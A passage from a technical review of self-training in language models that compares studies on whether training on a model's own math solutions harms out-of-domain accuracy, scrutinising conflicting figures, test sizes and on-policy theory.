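Yuan and colleagues trained each model on its own solutions from the start, without an initial round on the dataset's solutions. Their two smallest models were Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The table shows the change in scores, in percentage points, after one round of plain self-training. GSM8K is in-domain, and the other two sets are out-of-domain.

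| Model | GSM8K | SAT-Math | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 (contradicted elsewhere in the paper) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |
| Llama3-8B | −1.7 | −17.9 | −10.7 |

All eight out-of-domain changes in this table are losses, and some are large. But two of the four models also lost accuracy on GSM8K, where training was supposed to improve it. Llama3-8B fell from 55.1% to 53.4%, a drop small enough to be chance, and its score on MATH rose from 16.1% to 17.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 63.0% to 58.5%, which is less likely to be chance.

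A "superficial self-improved reasoner" is supposed to gain in the training domain while losing elsewhere, but Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse on GSM8K as well as on the other two sets. General damage from fine-tuning could explain this without superficial learning.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some models can't improve themselves, usually because they are already good at the task and have too little left to learn to make up for what they lose in training. Their GSM8K results fit this explanation: the two models that lost accuracy had started above 50%, and the two that gained had started lower. But there were only four models, which also differed in size and developer, so the results can't establish the rule. Wu and colleagues also found that their version of Llama3-8B kept improving on GSM8K, even though it had already reached 66.4% when self-training began.

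The extra datasets in the appendix show how much the results depend on the model. MathQA is a set of multiple-choice word problems. The figures are percentages before and after the first round.

| Test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 7.3 → 35.8 | 77.7 → 59.0 | 39.6 → 30.1 |
| ASDiv | 8.7 → 51.4 | 82.8 → 72.5 | 51.9 → 42.9 |
| MathQA | 37.9 → 29.5 | 62.5 → 24.9 | not reported |
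| MMLU-STEM | 34.2 → 34.6 | 53.6 → 40.1 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-1.5B lost accuracy on all four sets, and Llama2-7B lost accuracy on both sets reported for it. Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, became almost five times as accurate on SVAMP and almost six times as accurate on ASDiv. SVAMP and ASDiv contain elementary word problems from outside the training set, the kind of test on which a model that had learned only superficially should do badly.

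Before self-training, the 0.5B model had suspiciously low scores on the easier problem sets. It solved more than 30% of GSM8K but only 7.3% of SVAMP and 8.7% of ASDiv, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B did better on those two sets than on GSM8K. Most likely, the 0.5B model often found the right answer on SVAMP and ASDiv but gave it in a form that the automatic marker didn't recognise, and self-training taught it the expected form. If so, its large gains are not evidence that its reasoning improved.

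The same doubt applies to Llama2-7B's gain on GSM8K. The original model scored 3.6%, and one round of self-training raised its score to about 13%. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama2-7B for one round on the solutions included in GSM8K, it scored 41.6%. A model that starts so far below the score it can reach may gain several points just by learning to finish its solutions properly.

The main charts follow plain self-training for three rounds. In-domain accuracy stopped improving in the first or second round, earlier than in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, and accuracy on most of the out-of-domain sets declined. The appendix also gives scores for rounds two and three, but each of those rounds began from a merged model, an average of the trained and original weights, so the scores don't show the effect of repeated plain self-training.

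### Figures that disagree

The paper's most serious conflict is between two results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on MAWPS. In the chart that introduces the phenomenon, Yuan and colleagues show the model's score falling by 9.4 points after self-training, but a table in the appendix shows it rising from 12.8% to 32.9%.

The rise on MAWPS is more believable than the fall. It is consistent with the gains on SVAMP and ASDiv, which contain similar questions. The main text also treats MAWPS as an exception and suggests that it resembles the training data so closely that training "significantly improves performance". A fall of 9.4 points from 12.8% would leave 3.4%, the MAWPS score that another table lists for a merged model, so the chart may show that model's score instead of the self-trained one's. If so, one of the eight losses in the first-round table was really a gain of at least 20 points.

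The size of the effect on Llama2-7B is unclear because the paper gives different numbers in different places. Its opening chart shows a gain of 16.8 points on GSM8K and losses of 20.8 on SAT-Math, 25.1 on MAWPS and 25.2 on ASDiv. The first-round chart shows a gain of 9.3 on GSM8K and losses of 18.8 on SAT-Math and 11.5 on MAWPS, and the appendix gives a first-round loss of 9.0 on ASDiv. The opening chart may show a later round of plain self-training, when the losses had grown, but its caption doesn't confirm this. That chart also shows a gain of only 0.2 points on MATH, so even within the training domain, nearly all the improvement was on GSM8K.

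It is unclear whether Qwen2.5-1.5B improved in-domain, because a table and a chart disagree about its original MATH score. The table gives 24.3%, which would make the first-round score of 32.5% a gain of about eight points. The chart also includes the original score, but its scale begins at 28%, so either the table's figure is too low or the chart's is too high. If the chart is right, the gain was smaller, and there may have been none.

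The effect on this model looks much milder in another appendix table, which shows no change on SAT-Math after training, a slight gain on MMLU-STEM and a MathQA score of 55.5%, compared with 24.9% in the earlier table. But this table probably doesn't describe self-training, because its SAT-Math and MAWPS scores are identical to those reported for a version of the model trained on a larger model's solutions. The accompanying text doesn't mention the difference.

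The paper also doesn't make clear whether one model was trained on both MATH and GSM8K or a separate model was trained on each. It says that the models were trained on the two datasets "correspondingly". The tables give only one SAT-Math score and one MAWPS score per model, so if there were two models, readers can't tell which of them lost the accuracy.

Because of these conflicts, the exact sizes of the losses are unreliable, and Qwen2.5-0.5B shouldn't count as a clear example of the effect. The conflicts don't rule out the losses, since most of the reported changes for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B are in the same direction.

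### How precise the scores are

SAT-Math shows the largest average fall in the first-round table, but it may also be the least precise of the tests. Yuan and colleagues cite AGIEval for this test, a collection of human exam questions that includes 220 from the mathematics part of the SAT. Many of their scores are impossible on a test of that length. For example, they report a score of 18.8%, but the nearest possible scores with 220 questions are 18.6% and 19.1%. A score of 18.8% is possible with 32 questions, since six correct answers give 18.75%.

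The same holds for 28.1%, 53.1%, 68.8% and 87.5%, which correspond to 9, 17, 22 and 28 correct answers out of 32 but to no whole number out of 220. The first-round falls of 18.8, 15.6 and 25.0 points equal six, five and eight questions out of 32. This is strong evidence that the main SAT-Math results come from a 32-question test, though the paper does not state this.

Llama3-8B's score of 35.2% after self-training doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers on either test, and neither do scores of 49.3%, 52.8% and 53.8% elsewhere in the paper. A score of 52.3% is possible on a test with 220 questions but not on one with 32. Averaging over several sampled answers per question could produce such scores, as could using a different set of questions.

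The number of questions determines how far a score may be off by chance. For a model with true accuracy $p$ on a test of $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Qwen2.5-1.5B originally scored 75%. The standard error at that score is 7.7 percentage points with 32 questions and 2.9 points with 220. A different selection of similar questions could easily raise or lower a model's score on the shorter test by eight points.

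The models before and after training answered the same questions, so a better check is to count the questions on which they differ. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a net loss of five correct answers on SAT-Math. Even if it lost five and gained none, chance would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time. If it lost six and gained one, the figure is 12.5%. The drop is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whatever the split.

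The net loss of eight for Qwen2.5-1.5B is stronger evidence. The paper reports only total scores, not how many questions the model lost and how many it gained. The probability of a net change at least this large by chance is 0.8% if the model lost eight questions and gained none, about 4% if it lost ten and gained two, and 8% if it lost twelve and gained four. All four models' scores fell by a large amount, which is unlikely to be chance, but the individual figures are too imprecise to compare one model with another.

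Llama2-7B's score on SAT-Math fell by 18.8 points, from 25.0% to about 6%, or two questions out of 32. Random guessing on questions with four options gives 25% on average, and would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time. A model that had only become worse at mathematics should still pick the right option about a quarter of the time, so the result suggests that Llama2-7B often failed to pick an option, or picked one in a form that the marker couldn't read.

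Qwen2.5-1.5B shows signs of the same thing on MathQA, where each question has five options and random guessing would score about 20%. Its score fell to 24.9% after the first round of training and to 12.8% in the third, which started from a merged model. Multiple-choice results like these can't establish that a model has become worse at reasoning.

The drops on ordinary word problems are better evidence. These problems have numerical answers, like those in GSM8K, so a change of format is a less obvious explanation. The tests are also longer. SVAMP has 1,000 questions, and if Yuan and colleagues used all of them, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 18.7 points on SVAMP and Llama2-7B by 9.5, and both lost around ten points on ASDiv. These drops are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

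Standard errors like these reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Training the same model again with a different random order of examples, or a new sample of its solutions, would give a somewhat different result, and neither group reports repeated runs. Training settings such as the learning rate could make a larger difference. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate twice as high for Llama2-7B as Wu and colleagues did, and ten times as high for Llama3-8B. A higher learning rate moves a model further from its original weights and may make it lose more of its existing abilities. Neither group varied the learning rate, so some of the losses that Yuan and colleagues found might disappear if the models were trained on the same solutions at a lower rate.

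## Experiments that found no loss, or a gain

Before these two studies, researchers at Google had twice trained much larger models on their own solutions, and scores outside the training data mostly held steady or rose. Since 2025, other groups have reported gains in models comparable in size to those that lost accuracy, though these groups used different training methods.

### Large models trained on their own solutions

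In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM-540B on its own solutions without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training question at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers treated the most common final answer as correct and kept every solution that reached it. The most common answer is sometimes wrong, but on GSM8K's training questions it tended to have fewer solutions behind it when it was wrong, so these errors added little bad data.

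They first trained on one dataset at a time. On GSM8K, one round raised single-attempt accuracy from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that the original model reached by voting over many attempts. They then trained one model on questions from six datasets: GSM8K, a reading test that requires arithmetic, two multiple-choice sets on science and everyday knowledge, and two inference sets, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another. Each solution appeared in four formats, with or without worked examples in the prompt and with or without the reasoning, to keep the model from overfitting to one style. These are this model's scores, in per cent, on datasets outside those six.

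| Test | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA | Multiple-choice algebra problems | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| SVAMP | Elementary word problems | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| ANLI-A1 | Inference | 68.8 | 79.2 |
| RTE | Inference | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| MNLI (two test sets) | Inference | 72.0 and 74.0 | 81.8 and 82.2 |

Every score rose, but the large gains were on ANLI-A1 and MNLI, which closely resemble the two inference sets in the training mix. Huang, Gu and colleagues single out AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE as very different from anything in the mix, and scores on those rose by 1.0 to 3.2 points. The scores are consistent with test sets of 254 questions for AQUA and 277 for RTE, which would make the gains eight questions and three questions, and chance could easily account for either. The results are good evidence against a loss, but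 weaker evidence that the model improved at unfamiliar tasks.

The gains probably don't come from a better grasp of the answer format, because the original PaLM also saw worked examples in its prompt. Format might explain the gains in some of the small models that Yuan and colleagues trained. The best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, which the researchers attribute to less varied output. If they are right, PaLM's output became less varied while its scores outside the training domain improved.

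The method helped UL2, a public model with 20 billion parameters, much less. UL2's single-attempt score on GSM8K rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, and one of its inference scores fell by half a point. The paper gives no scores for UL2 outside the training datasets, so it doesn't show whether a smaller model would have kept its other abilities.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trained versions of PaLM 2 over several rounds, either on MATH or on 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. Google has not published the models' sizes. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics question and 64 to each programming problem. The researchers kept only solutions that matched the known answer or passed the problem's test cases, up to ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Each round of SFT started again from the original model.

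Training on MATH also raised scores on GSM8K, and further rounds helped on both. The largest model solved 41% of MATH's test questions after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so the later rounds helped in a way that extra sampling alone did not. But in programming, the first round brought most of the gain, and the second lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of short programming tasks. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied less than a third as many problems as MATH.

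The trained models also showed "no major degradation" on any task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks that were difficult for earlier models. The MATH-trained model did better than the original when both wrote out their reasoning. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, it scored higher than every model in an earlier comparison except GPT-4, but that ranking doesn't measure the effect of self-training.

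The pass@k results don't fit well with the idea that self-training only sharpens a model, making it repeat the solutions it already produces most often. The trained model scored higher than the original at every k tested, though its advantage was usually largest at k = 1, as sharpening would predict. The cap of ten solutions per problem may have helped it stay ahead at larger k.

### Slightly harder problems each round

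*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) made the training questions harder each round, whereas the experiments above kept them the same. Most of its models had only 14 million parameters and started from random weights, with no earlier training on ordinary text.

Their simplest task was addition with the digits written in reverse, so that 85513 + 68719 = 154232 becomes 31558 + 91786 = 232451. The model can then work as a person does on paper, starting with the units and carrying. The procedure ran as follows:

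1. Train a model on two million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits.
2. Have it answer 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than any it has trained on.
3. Add those answers to the training data, unchecked, and train the model further on everything collected so far, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
4. Repeat with sums one digit longer.

After enough rounds, the model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct answer to a sum longer than 16 digits. The paper's abstract gives the starting length as 10. A model that began by copying strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

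The method depends on a model being able to solve problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. A model trained on sums of up to $n$ digits is usually right on sums of $n+1$ digits, so its answers are good training data, and after training on them it is usually right on sums of $n+2$ digits. If the next problems are too hard, most of the new data is wrong. In multiplication, going straight from five-digit by five-digit problems to six-digit by six-digit ones gave poor results. Lee and colleagues instead lengthened one number at a time, starting with six-digit by one-digit problems.

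As training went on, the researchers could safely add several problem lengths at once, and the models reached ten-by-ten multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But the researchers decided how many lengths to add by measuring the models' accuracy on each length, which requires the correct answers. Pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters progressed to longer sums in fewer rounds than the small model.

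Errors are the main danger, because the model trains on each round's wrong answers in the next round. If its accuracy on each new length were 99% of the accuracy of the data it had just learned from, accuracy would fall to about 43% over the 84 rounds from 16 digits to 100. At 99.99% per round, it would stay above 99%. Lee and colleagues observed this kind of compounding in their runs and call it an "error avalanche". Accuracy on the next length was often lower than that of the training data, and the shortfall grew over the rounds until training failed.

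To find how much error causes a collapse, the researchers added wrong answers on purpose and trained the models for five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a threshold and then collapsed, and the threshold was higher in round 20 than in round 5. Answers with a dropped or slightly changed digit did more harm than random numbers, perhaps because they resemble mistakes the models already tend to make. The models also memorised their errors. With further training, they became less accurate on sums they had once answered wrongly, even as they learned to apply the same rule to longer sums.

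On harder tasks, unfiltered training failed. Ordinary addition deteriorated after a few rounds, and after seven rounds of multiplication the model solved only 13.7% of six-by-six problems. Two filters that need no answer key fixed this:

- Wrong answers were often too short, because the model had left out digits or steps. Discarding short answers carried ordinary addition to 70 digits with more than 98% accuracy.
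- Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For five-by-six multiplication, this raised the accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93.3%.

With both filters, the model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers almost without error. In a maze-solving task, checking that every move was legal worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. Most self-training on word problems uses the equivalent of the weaker check, which is to check only the final answer.

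These gains are far outside the range of the original data, but they are all on longer or larger versions of the same task. A program wrote the problems and could set their difficulty exactly, which is hard to do for word problems. Lee and colleagues tested each model on the task it had practised, so we can't tell from these experiments whether learning to add very long numbers made the Llama models worse at anything else.

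### Models that write their own questions

A model can also write its own training questions. In 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues showed PaLM ten real GSM8K questions and had it write more. Training on the questions it wrote raised its GSM8K score from 56.5% to 66.2%, while training on the real training set's questions raised it to 73.5%.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a whole system around the idea, using code as the source of truth. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the researchers run the program to get the true output. As solver, it sees two of these three items and must supply the other. It either predicts the output, finds an input that would produce it, or writes a program to fit several pairs of inputs and outputs. Reinforcement learning trains both roles, beginning from a single trivial example program. If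 $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and a task it always or never solves scores zero. Task difficulty can therefore rise with the model's ability without anyone setting a schedule.

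All the training tasks concern code, so mathematics is a test of transfer. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points, from 27.5% to 38.4%. The average for a version specialised for programming rose by 15.2 points, from 23.9% to 39.1%. Their average scores on separate programming tests rose by 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell on only one programming test, an extended version of HumanEval, by 1.9 points, or three of its 164 problems.

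The mathematics averages are less reliable than they look because three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 questions each but count as much as the others. Eleven extra correct answers on those three tests account for nearly half of the general model's gain. The model's final average is only slightly above the 37.0% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of the improvement may come from the base model learning to set out and finish an answer, which instruction training also teaches.

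Zhao and colleagues compare their gains with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected programming problems. Four of the six started from the Instruct version, which had less room to improve. The two that started from the programming version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics, which are fairer figures to compare with Zhao and colleagues' 15.2. The difference is still large, but the training runs also differed in many ways besides who wrote the problems.

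*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a questioner and a solver from the same model and trains them in turn by reinforcement learning on mathematics. It doesn't get answers by running code, so it treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward for questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree, and the solver trains only on questions with moderate agreement.

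*R-Zero* reports gains for Qwen3-4B-Base of 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. Two other models, with eight and three billion parameters, gained 3.81 and 3.65 points on general tests after three rounds. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran the same method on Qwen3-4B-Base for five rounds and found much smaller gains, at best 2.9 points on mathematics and 2.4 on three general tests.

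The results probably differ partly because each group measured the untrained model differently. *Agent0* (2025), a related system whose models can also run code, reports a score of 37.4% for untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Li and colleagues measured 51.4% for the same model on the same test. That 14-point gap is almost twice the average gain on general reasoning that R-Zero reports for this model. If the lower score is partly due to answers in the wrong format, some of the apparent transfer is also due to formatting.

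### Whether the gains last

Li and colleagues also ran R-Zero for longer than its inventors had. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests started at 46.2%, peaked at 49.1% in round three, and fell to 34.6% by round ten.

They trace the decline to the questions. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge samples of 200 questions from each round. The share that were valid (clear, complete and free of contradictions) fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.6% were valid. The filter uses disagreement among the solver's answers as a sign that a question is hard, but a broken question produces disagreement too. For example, if a question about Natalia's clips leaves out how many she sold in April, the solver will assume different numbers in different attempts.

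A controlled comparison supports this explanation. Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 generated questions, 507 of which were invalid, and another on a copy in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions and the other 766 were unchanged. The first solver averaged 46.5%, about the same as the untrained model, and the second averaged 49.9%. The repairs could also have improved the questions in other ways.

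The questions had also become repetitive. In the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample. R-Zero groups questions by shared wording to penalise repetition, so the questioner could keep setting the same problem in new words. The grouping had split the most common type into 22 clusters.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions before the loop begins and uses a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. After ten rounds, it scored 5.75 points above the untrained model in mathematics, its best result of the run. Over five rounds, its best gains were 4.0 points on the general tests and 3.9 on programming. The system relies on outside help, because the solver learned which questions to reject from labels by GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers also picked each method's best round by its test scores, which inflates the results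 for all of them. The ten-round comparison covers only mathematics, so it is unclear whether the gains in other subjects last as long.

### How the designs differ

The results conflict most directly on SVAMP. After self-training, PaLM-540B rose from 79.0% to 82.8%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 77.7% to 59.0% in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Both models started from almost the same score and completed one round of SFT on solutions to GSM8K questions. The difficulty of the test and the room for improvement therefore can't explain the difference, but the experiments also differ in several other ways.

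| Study | Parameters | Training questions | Later rounds start from | Tests elsewhere | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 7 billion; 70 billion | GSM8K, repeated | Latest model | Harder mathematics | Loss with SFT at 7 billion; gain with alternation at 70 billion |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | GSM8K and MATH, repeated | Losses already present after one round | Word problems, multiple choice | Mostly losses |
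| Huang, Gu and colleagues | 540 billion | Six datasets | One round only | Similar and different tasks | Gains |
| Singh and colleagues | Unpublished | MATH or APPS, repeated | Original model | Easier mathematics, other programming, general tasks | Gains or no change, with a dip on HumanEval in round two |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 million; 1 and 3 billion | New and harder each round | Latest model | Longer versions of the same task | Gains, if errors stay rare |
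| Zhao and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | New, self-written | Continuous training | Mathematics, other programming | Gains |
| R-Zero | 3 to 8 billion | New, self-written | Latest model | General reasoning | Early gains |

The SFT results divide by model size, with losses in models of at most eight billion parameters and gains in PaLM and PaLM 2. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Absolute Zero and R-Zero produced gains at three to eight billion parameters, though with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues compared models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters within one family, and the combined average for mathematics and programming rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The gains grew with size, but even the smallest model improved, so the comparison can't show whether greater size prevents losses. The closest test among the SFT studies is the 70-billion-parameter run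 by Wu and colleagues, but it also changed how the weights were updated.

Restarting from the original model is the only one of these differences that a study of SFT on fixed questions tested by itself. Singh and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model on APPS in two ways, either restarting from the original model each round or continuing from the latest one. The two versions did about equally well on APPS, but the one that restarted did substantially better on HumanEval. This result comes from one model and a test of 164 problems, with no repeated runs. Continuing from the latest model could help explain why Mistral-7B got worse at algebra over the rounds, since Wu and colleagues trained it that way. It can't explain the losses that Yuan and colleagues found after a single round, because there was no earlier round to continue from.

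Training on a mixture of tasks might protect a model by giving it practice in several answer formats and subjects. PaLM-540B was trained on six datasets, and the smaller models on one or two. But Singh and colleagues found transfer after training on MATH alone, so a mixture isn't always necessary. Zhao and colleagues removed task types from Absolute Zero one at a time. With only output prediction left, the mathematics average fell from 38.4% to 32.0%, still above the untrained model's 27.5%. Huang, Gu and colleagues had trained PaLM on single datasets, so they could have run the equivalent test for SFT, but they report scores outside the training datasets only for the mixed model.

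The effect of new questions is harder to assess. On APPS, repeating a small set of questions seems to have hurt in the second round. In Absolute Zero, the mathematics average fell by about five points when the proposer was no longer shown past tasks that its new ones should differ from. R-Zero's decline shows that newly written questions don't help if they are invalid or only reworded. None of the SFT studies compared repeated questions with new ones of the same kind and number while also measuring scores outside the training domain.

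Whether the test problems are easier or harder than the training problems may matter as much as how different they are. Singh and colleagues trained on competition mathematics and tested on easier word problems, whereas Wu and colleagues trained on word problems and tested on harder algebra. Skills could plausibly transfer more readily to easier problems than to harder ones. That would explain why those two results differ, but Yuan and colleagues found losses on elementary word problems, some of them easier than the training questions.

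The main remaining explanations for those losses are model size, the mixture of tasks and formats, and training details such as the learning rate and the number of solutions per question (three to six, compared with PaLM's 32). The starting model may matter too. Absolute Zero and R-Zero mostly began with raw models, which can gain by learning to answer properly, while the Qwen models that lost accuracy had already learned this through instruction training and could lose it. No study here has self-trained the same small model with SFT on GSM8K alone and on a mixture like PaLM's while holding everything else fixed. Nor has any compared the raw and instruction-trained versions of such a model under the same conditions.

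## Is self-generated data the cause? Comparisons with other data and training methods

The losses in these experiments could have come from training models on their own solutions, or from several passes of SFT on a narrow set of questions, which could damage a model no matter who wrote the solutions. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to train the same model on solutions to the same questions from another source. Yuan and colleagues did this while testing whether their remedy also works outside self-training.

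### The same models trained on a teacher's solutions

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the output of a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher here was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the students were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama2-7B. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in per cent, after one round of training on either kind of solution.

| Test | Answer | Original model | Own solutions | Teacher's solutions |
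|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 63.0 | 58.5 | 54.4 |
| MATH | Number or expression | 24.3 | 32.5 | 45.0 |
| MAWPS | Number | 90.0 | 85.9 | 72.8 |
| SVAMP | Number | 77.7 | 59.0 | 54.1 |
| SAT-Math | Option | 75.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| MathQA | Option | 62.5 | 24.9 | 55.5 |
| MMLU-STEM | Option | 53.6 | 40.1 | 54.5 |

The teacher's scores on SVAMP, MathQA and MMLU-STEM come from the unlabelled appendix table discussed earlier, which probably describes the distilled model.

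The out-of-domain results differed by answer format. Training on the model's own solutions did far more harm than training on the teacher's on the three multiple-choice tests, but less on the two sets of word problems, where the average loss was about 11 points compared with 20 for the teacher's solutions. If learning from its own text had made the model reason more superficially, the effect should have been clearest on the word problems. Answer format may instead explain the multiple-choice results.

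Training on the teacher's solutions also produced the pattern that Yuan and colleagues call superficial. The MATH score rose by about 21 points, while SVAMP fell by 24 and MAWPS by 17. A model can therefore improve in one part of its training domain and get worse outside it even when it wrote none of its training text.

The results for Llama2-7B favour the teacher throughout.

| Test | Original model | Own solutions | Teacher's solutions |
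|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.6 | 12.9 | 49.2 |
| SAT-Math | 25.0 | 6.2 | 18.8 |
| MAWPS | 64.1 | 52.6 | 55.1 |

Both SAT-Math scores after training are below chance, so only MAWPS is useful for comparing the two kinds of solution. Their scores on it differ by 2.5 points, and a second training run could plausibly reverse a gap that small.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that training on self-generated data reduces generalisation more than ordinary SFT does. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost an average of 20 points across the five out-of-domain tests after training on its own solutions, compared with 9 after training on the teacher's, but the multiple-choice tests account for all of that difference. Yuan and colleagues also cite weight changes after training on a small human-written dataset, but those measurements don't include test scores.

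The two training sets probably also differed in size, though Yuan and colleagues don't report the size of either. A model that solves more questions has more solutions left after filtering, and more of them answer hard questions. If Llama2-7B had solved GSM8K's training questions at the same low rate as its test questions, three attempts at each of the 7,473 questions would have left only about 800 solutions. The prompts for generating the data included worked examples, which probably raised that number, but a 7B teacher would still have produced many more. A fair comparison would use the same questions and the same number of solutions to each.

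They also distinguish their phenomenon from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a model needs for old ones. They say the self-trained model has overfitted to its own biased text rather than forgotten much. Their tests can't distinguish the two explanations, because Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 90% of MAWPS before training, so a lower score afterwards is both a failure to generalise and the loss of an ability the model already had.

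### Why a model's own text should do less damage

Research on forgetting suggests that a model's own text ought to be the safer choice. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, credit on-policy data, or text from the current model, with reducing forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tie forgetting to how far training moves a model's output, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over possible solutions $y$, it is

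$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and it grows as $P$ puts more probability on solutions that $Q$ makes unlikely. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. The penalties of infinity and 0.34 in the earlier comparison of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the divergences in the two directions.

In the word problem used earlier, the original model set up an equation half the time, tried values 20% of the time, and otherwise got the answer wrong. If $P$ is the new model and $Q$ is the original, the divergence depends on how the new model reaches its answers.

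| New model | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| Uses both correct methods in their original proportions | 0.36 |
| Always sets up an equation | 0.69 |
| Always tries out values | 1.61 |
| Always uses a method that the original chose once in 1,000 attempts | 6.91 |

All four models always answer the training question correctly, so their accuracy on it doesn't show how far they have moved. Reinforcement learning tends to stay near the top of the table because it can only reward solutions that the current model produces, and those rarely use a one-in-a-thousand method. SFT on a teacher's solutions can end up at the bottom because the teacher may use that method most of the time. Training on filtered self-generated solutions should also stay near the top.

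If forgetting depends on this distance, Yuan and colleagues' models should have forgotten less when trained on their own solutions than when trained on the teacher's. Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores on word problems fit this prediction, but its multiple-choice scores contradict it. Llama2-7B should have shown the effect more clearly because its teacher came from a different model family, but its own solutions gave no better results than the teacher's on any reported test.

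### How a saved set of solutions stops being on-policy

Part of the answer may be that self-generated text is on-policy only when training starts. For samples $y$ from the current model $p_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\right]=0,$$

because the probabilities of all solutions must always sum to one. An SFT step on fresh, unfiltered samples therefore leaves the model unchanged on average. If the researchers keep only correct solutions, the average step moves the model toward correct answers and in no other direction.

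This holds only while the model being trained is the one that wrote the text. After the first update, the average step on the saved solutions also pulls the model back toward the wording of its earlier version. The first pass raises the probability of each saved solution, and the second pass raises it again. Fresh samples would offset this because they would include wordings that the saved set lacks.

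The effect can be large because any single solution is very improbable. Suppose a solution has 100 words and the original model gives each word a probability of 0.8. The whole solution then has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. If three such solutions are saved for a question, the training loss is lowest when the model writes only those three, each a third of the time. That model's divergence from the original would be about 21, compared with 0.36 for a model that only stopped making mistakes. Three passes won't take a model that far, but the objective favors moving in this direction, and nothing in plain SFT counteracts it.

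In both studies that found losses, the sampling settings added to the mismatch by making even the first batch of solutions less varied than the models' ordinary output.

Reinforcement learning isn't perfectly on-policy either. In one common recipe, researchers generate solutions in batches of 512 and update the model on 128 at a time, so the last update in a batch uses solutions from a slightly older version of the model. They then discard those solutions, whereas Yuan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained on theirs three times.

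If this account is right, self-training with frequently refreshed solutions should do less harm than training on a saved set of the same size. Neither study that found losses tested this. Wu and colleagues generated new solutions in each round, but only after three full passes through the previous set, and their model still got worse at algebra.

In self-distillation, one copy of a model receives extra information, such as a worked solution, and acts as teacher to a copy that doesn't have it. Because the two copies share weights and style, the training targets stay close to what the student would write, which should protect its other abilities. STaR's hints work in a similar way.

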